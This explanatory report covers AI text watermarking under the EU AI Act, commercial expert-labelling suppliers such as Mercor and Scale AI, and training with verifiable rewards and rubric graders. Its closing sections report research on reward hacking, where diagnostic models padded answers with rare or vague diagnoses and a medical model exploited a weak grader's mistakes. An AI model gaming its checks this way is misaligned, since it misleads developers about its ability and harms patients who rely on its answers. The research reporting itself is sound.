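Most of the large providers began marking text in 2026 because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. The methods must be reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) criticised this standard for giving no guidance on how well existing watermarks meet it.

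The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply.

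*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, summarizes the final text's main provisions for providers. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Shorter text is exempt because it gives a detector too little to work with. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that someone checking a document doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn. They can do this with a common interface that passes queries to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content, a shared detector, or something equivalent.

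The threshold excludes a lot of expert material. A drug-interaction entry like the one the pharmacist consulted may be a single paragraph, as may the shortened radiology report. The Act also makes an exception for AI that only assists a human writer. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, Puccetti (2026) observes that the law doesn't define assistance and suggests that it might cover standard editing and grammar correction of human text. A hospital could argue that the exception covers a tool that tidies up reports, even if the tool sometimes drops a recommendation.

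According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) wrote that Google had reservations about adding regulation while the technology was still changing, and worried that overlapping labels would confuse people.

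### What the providers do

Anthropic watermarks the output of its supported models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. By early December it covered the Claude 5 models and several older ones, though the company warns that for six of the older models the watermark isn't reliable under every setting.

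A positive watermark test means that Claude was probably involved in the text. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and it contains no information about the user. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark is sparser in factual passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't affect the choice of word. A translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word, but light proofreading may leave no detectable mark because Claude chose only a few.

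Translation is the awkward case for expert text. Suppose a cardiologist in Osaka writes up her own patients in Japanese and has Claude translate the paper into English. The observations and judgments are hers, but a collector who discards every marked document will discard her paper. If a colleague in Boston asked Claude for a conclusion and rewrote it in her own words, her text would probably pass. A strict filter would therefore remove more of the work of experts whose first language isn't English.

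The collector may not be able to run the filter. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the detector as a private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. A company assembling training data from the web is in none of these groups, though Anthropic plans to widen access.

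OpenAI has been more cautious. It built a text watermark years ago but did not release it. In 2024 it called getting around the method "trivial" and said the watermark might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, The Decoder (2024) reported. OpenAI introduced a new watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex apply the mark only for users in the EU, and companies using the models through OpenAI's API have to switch it on themselves, so a legal memo generated with ChatGPT in Chicago has no mark. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

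OpenAI published detection rates for a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Rewording also weakens the signal, so a thorough copy editor may erase much of it without meaning to.

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 or earlier. Mistral, a French company, announced its own design on 2 December 2026. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral reports detecting 91 to 95% of marked 256-token passages with a false-positive target of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate used for OpenAI's figures. It also reports that its method outperformed both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral ran that comparison itself, so an independent one would be more convincing, but the result makes it hard to dismiss text watermarks as too weak for ordinary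 prose.

Outsiders can also check, without the key, whether a provider marks its output. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of one production model, draws on a test by Gloaguen and colleagues. The auditor has the model make the same word choice many times, varying the words immediately before it separately from the rest of the prompt. If the model avoids a word after certain preceding words, regardless of the rest of the prompt, a watermark is a likely cause. The test works only when more than one word is reasonably likely, and ordinary word preferences can resemble a watermark, so the test is better for raising suspicion of a watermark than for establishing whether there is one.

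### Models that anyone can download

All the marks above depend on whoever runs the model to apply them. Users of an open-weights model download its numerical parameters and control the program that draws each token, so a watermark in that program is optional. Google released SynthID-Text for such users in 2024, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* presents it as a setting that works with any language model. A hospital that wants to label its own drafts could turn it on, but someone filling a website with generated health advice has little reason to.

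*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the mark into the model's weights instead. It alters the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token, so that the model favours certain tokens depending on the meaning of the preceding text. Ordinary software running the model then produces marked text. On two older models with about seven billion parameters each, the detector caught at least 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. In the same experiments, the 2023 favoured-words scheme caught more than 99% of passages based on books but about 91% of those based on Wikipedia, which fits the expectation that factual text is harder to mark.

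Open models are hard to mark durably because people usually modify them. They compress them to run on cheaper hardware, merge them with others or train them further on their own data. Bakshi and colleagues cite research which found that no marking method then available stayed detectable after such changes. Their own method holds up better than earlier ones, but developers can't apply it to a model whose original weights are already public. Capable open models already released without a mark will therefore keep producing unmarked text for as long as anyone uses them. In addition, DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish open weights, and neither has signed the Code.

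### What a missing mark tells a collector

To build a human archive from the web, a data collector needs to infer that a person wrote any unmarked document. Anthropic warns against this inference. The text may have come from a model before it had a watermark, or from another company's model. It may be too short to carry a detectable mark, or someone may have edited it, translated it or mixed it with other writing. Anthropic and OpenAI also started marking text only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, so most of what their models wrote in between will remain unmarked.

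A clean result is stronger evidence of human authorship when detectors catch more of the generated text. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 new medical articles are generated. Models with watermarks wrote 80% of the 300, and detectors find three quarters of the watermarked articles. The collector removes 180 generated articles and, with a false-positive rate of 1%, also loses seven human ones. Of the 813 that remain, 120 are generated, so contamination falls from 30% to about 15%.

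To bring it down to 1%, the detectors would have to catch nearly 98% of generated articles, including those from open models and those rewritten by people. Rules for providers cannot achieve that while capable unmarked models are freely available.

The inference is weaker still for labels. A bare verdict or grade has no wording to mark and no style for a detector to examine. A written justification would give the detector more to examine, but it may well be under 200 tokens unless it runs to several paragraphs.

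Detecting a watermark doesn't prove much either. Puccetti warns that a watermark robust enough to survive editing also allows forgery. Someone can change what a marked text says without removing the mark, so that a dangerous claim about a drug appears to come from a reputable company's model. Marks that resist forgery, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Puccetti concludes that no single technique meets all of the Act's requirements and suggests combining them. For generated medical documents, Puccetti favours metadata.

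### The limits of any watermark

Better engineering won't completely prevent people from removing watermarks. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark while preserving the text's quality. The attacker must be able to tell whether a changed text is still as good as the original, and must be able to make changes that preserve quality often enough to eventually reach many other good texts. The result covers any watermark that meets these assumptions, including ones not yet invented, and holds even if the key stays secret.

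Both assumptions are plausible for an essay or a general health article, which a writer could phrase in thousands of acceptable ways. They are less plausible for a table of doses, where almost any change makes the text wrong. But this does little to help the case for marking, because a watermark also depends on having many acceptable wordings, and such a table allows very few.

The theorem concerns people who try to remove a mark, and it doesn't show that removal is easy or common. Someone who posts a generated article about back pain to attract advertising usually has no reason to remove the mark. Annotators paid for human judgments and companies that sell "verified human" data at a higher price do have a reason, so watermarks are least dependable where buyers have the most money at stake.

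### Filtering in bulk

Supporters can reply that a collector who wants billions of words for training doesn't need certainty about each page. Halving the contamination, as in the example of the medical articles, is worth losing seven good articles in 700. Marking also becomes more useful as people switch to newer models, provided the companies that make those models mark their output.

A collector can also detect more generated text by pooling a website's pages and testing them together. Suppose a site publishes short, factual drug summaries from a single watermarked model, with 52% favoured words and 250 words to a page. No single page gives a useful result, but 40 pages contain the 10,000 words the test needs for a z of 4. The collector can then drop the whole site, including pages on which the detector found nothing. If a person wrote half of the pages, the overall share falls to 51% and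 the collector needs 160 pages. That is still realistic for a large site, though dropping it would also discard some good human pages. Pooling only works if the site's text comes from a watermarked model.

Checking for many providers' marks increases the number of false positives. If a collector discards every document flagged by at least one of 20 detectors, and each detector independently flags 1% of human documents by mistake, the collector will lose about 18% of human documents. If each detector's error rate is 0.1%, the loss is about 2%. A shared detector therefore needs much stricter thresholds than a single company's tool, which makes it miss more generated passages, especially short and technical ones.

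Puccetti proposes a central verifier, which would check any signed metadata first and then pass the text to each participating provider's detector. This would fit the Code's requirement for interoperable detection, but a collector would have to send out every document it wanted to check. A hospital can't do that with patient records, so it would need a detector that runs on its own computers, which the Code allows. The Code also requires providers to offer detection free of charge in principle, according to Freshfields, but it guarantees unlimited use only to certain groups, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and not to an AI developer with a billion pages to filter.

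## The case for paying experts for new judgments

Developers can also hire experts to answer their questions instead of relying on the web. Suppose the man who takes sertraline asks about a painkiller that reached pharmacies last month. No archive from before 2022 mentions it, and a model may have written many of the web pages that do. A pharmacist can read the trial data, work out an answer and sign it. On this view, developers can keep buying expert knowledge as long as there are experts to ask.

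For some purposes, developers have little choice but to pay for new judgments. An archive can't contain a doctor's opinion of a chatbot that didn't exist when the archive closed, so someone qualified has to read at least a sample of the chatbot's answers. Developers who pay for judgments can also choose the questions. A hospital's old reports record what the radiologist thought worth mentioning at the time, but a developer who hires a radiologist can ask how sure she is and which mistake would hurt the patient most.

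An expert hired to make new judgments still looks things up on the web, and a model may have written some of what she reads. But a developer can tell her which references to use and have her note the ones she relied on.

### The suppliers

Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing are among the main companies that find experts for AI developers. Three of them started out in recruitment. According to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, Mercor's founders began in 2023 by matching programmers in India with American start-ups. Turing also placed programmers, and Handshake ran a job site for college students. That background helps because finding forty licensed anaesthetists in a week is much harder than building software to collect their grades.

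Most revenue figures for these companies come from leaks and interviews. The Information, a technology news site, saw Mercor's financial documents and spoke to two people familiar with Handshake's finances. Heath (2026) interviewed the head of Scale in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*. The figures for Surge and Turing are older.

| Firm | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
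| Mercor | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion gross, annualised, from AI training in 2026 | The Information |
| Scale AI | $1 billion, annualised, in 2025 | Heath |
| Surge AI | More than $1.2 billion in 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Turing | About $300 million, annualised, in early 2025 | Contrary Research |

These numbers are hard to compare. Gross revenue includes what a firm pays its experts, and an annualised figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

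The most quoted figure for Mercor is a gross annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, which means it billed about $167 million that month. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, takes the figure from a briefing in The Information. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, traces it to a July post on X by Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-chief executive. Lazarus calls it annual recurring revenue, a term from subscription software that doesn't suit a business whose customers buy one project at a time. Sacra, an investment researcher, estimates in *Mercor* that the rate was $3 billion by the end of October.

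Most of this money goes to the experts. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the leaked documents. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, billings of $2 billion a year leave Mercor about $660 million for its own staff, computing and other costs. Mercor expects the margin to reach 56% by 2030, when less than half of what buyers pay would go to experts. Experts' pay needn't fall, because part of the change could come from selling more software.

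*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Few of them can be doing much of this work. Average pay was $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research. At that rate, two thirds of June's billings paid for about 1.3 million hours, which is 16 minutes each for five million people, or full-time work for about 8,000. Contrary Research counted just over 30,000 active contractors in October 2025. That is probably a better guide to how many experts a buyer could reach, though the business has grown a lot since.

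Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for some physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates are often the top of a range.

### One project from specification to delivery

Suppose a developer wants a gold set of 1,000 questions about drug interactions, each answered by three pharmacists. The developer's staff first write a specification covering who qualifies (say, pharmacists with a current licence and five years in practice), which reference works they may use, what form an answer takes, and what happens when the three disagree. A vague specification wastes money because pharmacists who interpret "serious interaction" differently will produce different labels even if they agree about the drugs.

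The supplier then advertises the job. Contrary Research describes the process at Mercor. A pharmacist uploads her details and talks to an AI voice agent for 20 minutes about her CV and her field. She can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles add a written exercise. If she passes, Mercor can reuse the result for later projects. Outside companies check her identity and background before she starts. A careful buyer will also ask for her licence number and look it up with the state board, since a good interview doesn't prove that she is licensed.

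Before she can begin, she also signs an agreement that binds her to confidentiality and assigns the rights in her work. She might then write a question, an answer and marking criteria. Two other pharmacists answer the question without seeing her answer, and a senior reviewer compares the three answers and sends back any question with more than one defensible answer. Suppliers also dismiss contractors they catch using chatbots, although catching them is difficult.

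The buyer should insist on receiving all three pharmacists' answers to each question, each with a date, the references used and a code identifying the pharmacist. If the supplier delivers only the majority verdict, the buyer can't tell a two-to-one split from a unanimous answer. The codes let the buyer recheck a careless pharmacist's other answers.

### From preferences to simulated workplaces

A preference between two answers is the cheapest judgment to buy, but it applies only to that pair. A rubric stays useful longer because a model grader can apply it to any later answer to the same question. For the first version of APEX, a Mercor test of professional work, about 100 experts helped develop 200 cases that would each take a professional between one and eight hours. The rubrics averaged 29 criteria.

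Developers who want models to carry out whole jobs now also buy simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning environments. Lazarus compares them to flight simulators. Suppliers copy ordinary office programs and fill them with realistic files. A model works through a task there, and a program scores the result. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

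A simulated hospital pharmacy might contain a patient's record, a queue of prescriptions and a telephone line to the ward. A pharmacist decides that the model should hold the ibuprofen and call the doctor, and a programmer writes a check for both actions. The check is then applied to every attempt at the task, perhaps 50,000 in one training run, which makes very efficient use of her time if she is right. But if she failed to notice that the patient already takes a drug to protect the stomach, which makes the ibuprofen acceptable, the check will penalise the correct decision every time.

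### What a gold set costs

If each of the three pharmacists spends 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 questions, the work takes 1,500 hours. At $85 an hour, their pay comes to $127,500. A supplier that keeps 33% of its billings would charge about $190,000. The table applies the same arithmetic to the higher rates that recruiters advertised in October.

| Hourly pay | Paid to experts | Charged to the buyer |
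|---|---|---|
| $85 | $127,500 | $190,000 |
| $170 | $255,000 | $381,000 |
| $400 | $600,000 | $896,000 |

If a senior pharmacist also reviews each question for 15 minutes at the same rate, the total rises to about $222,000. If the questions don't already exist, writing them with reference answers and marking schemes would add $130,000 to $220,000 at the prices in *LexRubric*.

For that money the buyer can measure a model fairly precisely. If the model gets 90% of the 1,000 questions right, the margin of error is about two percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one, but not to rank two good models that differ by one point.

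A university department would struggle to find $190,000 for a single test, but that is a small sum for a large AI company. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 would have paid for more than 3,000 such tests.

### Who gets to see the labels

Very little of what these companies produce becomes public. Developers have a decent reason to keep labels secret when the labels form a test, because once the answers are on the web, models will train on them and the scores will no longer measure their ability well. Developers also want to keep an advantage they paid for.

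Secrecy harms everyone else. Five developers may each pay three pharmacists to answer the same question, with no way to compare the answers. Outside researchers can't check the answers for mistakes. If a pharmacist finds an error in the reference database while working, her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling its publisher. And if a developer abandons the project, the judgments may sit on a server until someone deletes them.

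A handful of buyers also decide which questions experts answer. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. The Information lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Mercor told investors that these companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other businesses order their own tests. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, also from The Information, reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese model developers. More customers would reduce the dependence on a few buyers, but a bank that pays for judgments about its own procedures has even less reason than a model developer to publish them.

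Public tests of AI models cover some professions much less than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public tests to the 923 occupations in a US government list. Only 208 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. Five of the seven legal occupations met that standard, but only 12 of the 89 in healthcare practice did. Mercor sells the kind of tests that are missing, so it benefits from a map with large gaps. It also counted only agentic tests that current models have not yet mastered, which excludes many ordinary medical question sets. Still, the imbalance between law and healthcare is hard to explain by those choices alone.

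A developer may also stop paying for expert judgments in a field once its models do well there. Foody argues that better models increase the demand for specialist knowledge, and total spending so far supports this, but the money shifts to different kinds of data. When OpenAI cut back its work with Scale in 2025, it said it had been looking for suppliers of more specialised data. Keeping old answers current is dull work that mostly benefits people other than the buyer. A developer whose model answers every mammography question correctly has little reason to order more, and may not notice when the screening age changes a year later.

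### When a competitor owns the supplier

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale's customers included Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google. Developers give their suppliers unreleased prompts, test sets and product plans, as Sacra explains in *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*. A competitor who saw an order for 1,000 questions about drug interactions could infer that a health product was coming, and might learn from the questions where the developer's current model fails.

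Within days of Scale's deal with Meta, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI said it had begun the phase-out before the deal and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. Google and xAI reportedly paused their work with Scale too.

Scale's managers insisted nothing had changed for customers. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said Meta had "no preferential access" (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). The finance chief told CNBC that Scale was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major AI companies (reposted by Newsio, 2025). A spokesperson had earlier said that Meta had no voting power. But the finance chief would not discuss particular customers, and Scale's website did not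 list OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Scale recovered from the loss of these customers. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's best year for revenue and says its data business did best in the second half, after the deal. Scale has since tried to rely less on labelling, and Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) describes Droege presenting it as a company that builds and installs AI systems. But leaving Scale made continuity harder for the developers. A new supplier brings different pharmacists and instructions, so labels from before and after the switch may not be comparable.

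Nvidia and Salesforce, which both build AI products, invested in Mercor in November 2026. The whole round raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which is less than 4% of the company, so their stakes are far smaller than Meta's stake in Scale.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. They got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that many AI companies use. According to Lazarus, the stolen material included Social Security numbers, passport scans, interview recordings, facial biometrics, and internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its training systems. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale. A class action against Mercor followed in California in April.

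Much of this material existed because Mercor verifies its experts' identities. A thief with a doctor's passport scan and a recording of her face and voice could more easily impersonate her to another supplier, so such a breach could weaken identity checks across the market. Stolen test questions would also be a problem, because a test loses its value if its answers circulate.

Foody told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. But Meta is an exception, since Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost its work with Meta because of the breach, and 茄子 reports that this work was still on hold in late July. Mercor's revenue still doubled in the months after the attack, which suggests either that customers were satisfied with its response or, as Lazarus suggests, that they had no other supplier at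 that scale.

### Pay, status and borrowed documents

Suppliers generally treat the people who do this work as independent contractors. Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI in May 2025, arguing that they were employees and that the companies owed them wages and benefits. Scale said it complied with the law and would defend itself. California law makes the companies' position difficult because it generally treats a worker as an employee unless, among other things, the work falls outside the hiring company's usual business. It is hard to argue that labelling falls outside the usual business of a company that sells labels, though the law exempts some licensed professions.

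Poor conditions can also make the labels worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a target time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small and comes from organisations that campaign on the issue, and few of these workers are in a similar position to a lawyer paid $400 an hour. But the 30 minutes per question in the cost example is also a target time. If a hard question needs 50 minutes, the pharmacist has to work 20 minutes unpaid or submit a guess, unless the buyer lets her claim the extra time.

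Experts may also bring material that isn't theirs. Many of Mercor's contractors used to work for banks and law firms, and some still do. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Foody said the company tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but conceded that "there are things that happen". A lawyer may use the skill she gained at her old firm, but the firm owns its memos, which may contain clients' secrets. If she copies one, the buyer pays for a new judgment but gets an old one with a false record of its origin. ROSS had a similar problem in its dispute with Thomson Reuters because its supplier's drafters had worked from Westlaw headnotes.

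The suppliers have also accused each other of taking secrets. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had downloaded confidential documents about customers before joining Mercor. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the files.

### Public and academic alternatives

Researchers have built shared sets of expert labels for much less, usually because the experts volunteered. In 2021 the Atticus Project, a non-profit group of lawyers, released more than 13,000 labels on 510 contracts. Law students did much of the labeling and experienced lawyers checked it. The researchers estimated that the same work would have cost over $2 million at commercial rates. Anyone can inspect the labels and report mistakes, but volunteers work slowly and choose subjects that interest them.

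Public money can provide steadier work. Since 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run TREC, a series of tests for search engines. Assessors judge which documents answer each query, and the organisers then publish the judgments for everyone to use. During the pandemic, people with biomedical training judged which research documents answered queries about COVID-19. The institute sells no search engine, so competing companies can trust it to hold the answers until the test is over.

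AI companies also publish some of what they buy. OpenAI released HealthBench, and Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. But the company still decides what subject a release covers and whether anyone updates the answers.

A public body could order the set of 1,000 drug questions from a commercial supplier, publish 200 of them with all three pharmacists' answers, and keep the other 800 for testing models on request. Outsiders could judge the quality of the work from the published answers, and developers could not train on the rest. Shojania and colleagues found that about 12% of medical reviews went out of date each year. If the drug answers needed new judgments at the same rate, those judgments would cost about $23,000 a year at the same pay and margin.

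## The case for relying on fewer human labels

A training run needs far more grades than a developer could buy from experts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and had it write 16 answers to each, which makes about 320,000 answers to grade in one pass through the questions. If a pharmacist paid $85 an hour needed five minutes per answer, and the company supplying her kept 33% of what it billed, one pass would cost about $3.4 million. Gunjal and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the grader instead.

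Supporters of this approach think developers can get most of their training signal without experts. A program can grade any answer that can be checked mechanically, such as a proof, a piece of code or a prediction about an experiment. A model can grade much of the rest by applying principles or criteria that people wrote down once. Experts then label only a small gold set, which developers use to measure how far off the graders are. A developer who needs 200 labels rather than 200,000 can afford to assign several experts to each label and ask them what they read.

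Mechanical checks also offer some protection from contamination. A proof checker gives the same result whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof, and an answer that has passed a sound check is safer to train on than unfiltered generated text.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. For example, a question might ask for the dose of paracetamol for a 20-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, which is 300 milligrams. The model answers 16 times, and the program gives 1 to each answer that comes to 300 and 0 to the others. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to those differences.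 If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Somebody still has to write the question and supply the answer, but the program can then mark any number of attempts for almost nothing. Mathematicians can do without even the answer key, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. It can therefore mark a proof of something nobody has proved before. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) cites the Aristotle system, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean verified.

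Other fields have such checks for some questions and not for others.

| Field | A program can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Dose arithmetic; a diagnosis that a biopsy confirmed; whether a given database lists a drug interaction | Whether to treat; which of several acceptable treatments suits a patient |
| Law | Deadlines; tax owed; eligibility for a benefit; whether a cited statute exists | Whether someone acted reasonably; how to balance competing rights |
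| Science | Formal proofs; code; whether two formulas describe the same molecule; numerical predictions | Whether an experiment is worth running; whether a result supports a theory |

Heydari and Leowald propose making more of law checkable by translating statutes into a language based on Catala, a programming language for legal rules. Each rule is written with its exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict that a person has to resolve. Catala has exposed a bug in the official software that calculates French family benefits. For a question of proportionality, the program could confirm only that an argument covers every required step.

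Their proposal is only a design, and its weak point is translating law into code. When researchers had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law, 88.8% of its output was valid Catala syntax, but valid code can still misstate the law. A lawyer would have to check the code against the statute, though only once per statute rather than once per answer.

### What verifiable rewards have achieved

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 2.73 million questions whose answers came from court documents. They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for accuracy and for things like citing real statutes. On a test of 3,462 real cases, the model's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.779, compared with 0.747 for a preview version of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro.

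About nine tenths of that gain came from training the model to imitate the answers, before reinforcement learning began. Hu and colleagues didn't have to commission the rulings, because judges had already written them as part of their work, but the model still learned from a very large number of expert judgments. The result therefore supports reusing old rulings more than it supports doing without experts.

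Science offers a wider range of checks. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for chemical equivalence, for overlap between predicted and known sites, and for numerical answers within a set tolerance. Some of these compare the model's answer with scientists' annotations, so they still rely on human labels, which a program applies. If an annotation is wrong, the program will consistently reward answers that match the error.

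Training on one kind of check may also do little for related work. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a model analysed experiments in simulated laboratories while a program checked its decisions. Its success on new replication tasks rose from 58% after eight training updates to 72% after sixteen. On method-comparison tasks, which this training didn't cover, it went from 11 successes in 64 attempts to 8, a drop that could easily be chance. But a second model that also trained on comparing methods finished with 21 successes, while its replication score ended at 58%. Each model had only one training run, so these figures are rough.

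### How a check goes wrong

Models often find ways to satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Diagnosis is easy to hack because doctors can word the same diagnosis in many ways, so a model usually has to judge whether an answer matches the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models added rare diseases to every case, which could match by chance, or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The remedy was to compare each answer with the wrong diagnoses considered in the original case reports. An answer that also fits most of those is too vague to earn the reward.

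A correct answer can also come from a bad procedure. A chatbot might tell the man with the sore back to avoid ibuprofen without asking what else he takes, and be right only because he takes sertraline. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that checking only the final decision can reward a procedure that fails when the case changes. Rewarding the intermediate steps would help, but someone with clinical training has to say which steps matter.

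Mechanical checks can be circular. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open source models, looked at tasks that a model had failed in all four attempts. Many of these failures were false, most often because the reference solution and the checking program shared a mistake. Both had derived the answer in the same way, so their results matched and the program rejected every correct answer. The developers now put the expected answer back into the original problem to see whether it works.

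### Feedback under a written constitution

Most questions of good conduct cannot be checked automatically. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human labels for these questions with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. A model first answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices serve as preference labels for reinforcement learning, just as human choices would.

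Bai and colleagues used this AI feedback to make the model less harmful and kept using human preferences to train for helpfulness. That division was sensible because a model can usually detect whether an answer follows a principle such as admitting uncertainty or not encouraging self-harm. But applying the principle "Prefer the answer that a careful pharmacist would give" requires the pharmacist's knowledge. If the grader's training data omitted the bleeding risk, the principle won't supply that information.

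### Rubrics and the models that apply them

Rubrics put some of that missing knowledge into the instructions. As in the ibuprofen example, the reward is usually the share of the available points that an answer earns. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer". They got better results when the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten than when they added up the criteria.

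Researchers tested how much expertise a rubric needs by training otherwise similar models in several ways and comparing them on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What the grader received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
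| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can apparently write the criteria about as well as people can if it has a good answer to work from, which could save experts' time. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of the improvement may be skill at satisfying that particular grader.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly being rewarded for the grader's mistakes.

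A third of the grader's mistakes involved criteria with more than one part. If a criterion required an answer to mention bleeding and ask about ulcers, the grader might accept an answer that did only one. The medical model eventually lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader, the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

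Using a better grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. Strong models given the rubric preferred the answers from after training, but strong models judging without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Most criteria test whether an answer includes something, so a long answer with a few errors can score very well. Negative criteria catch only errors that the rubric's author foresaw.

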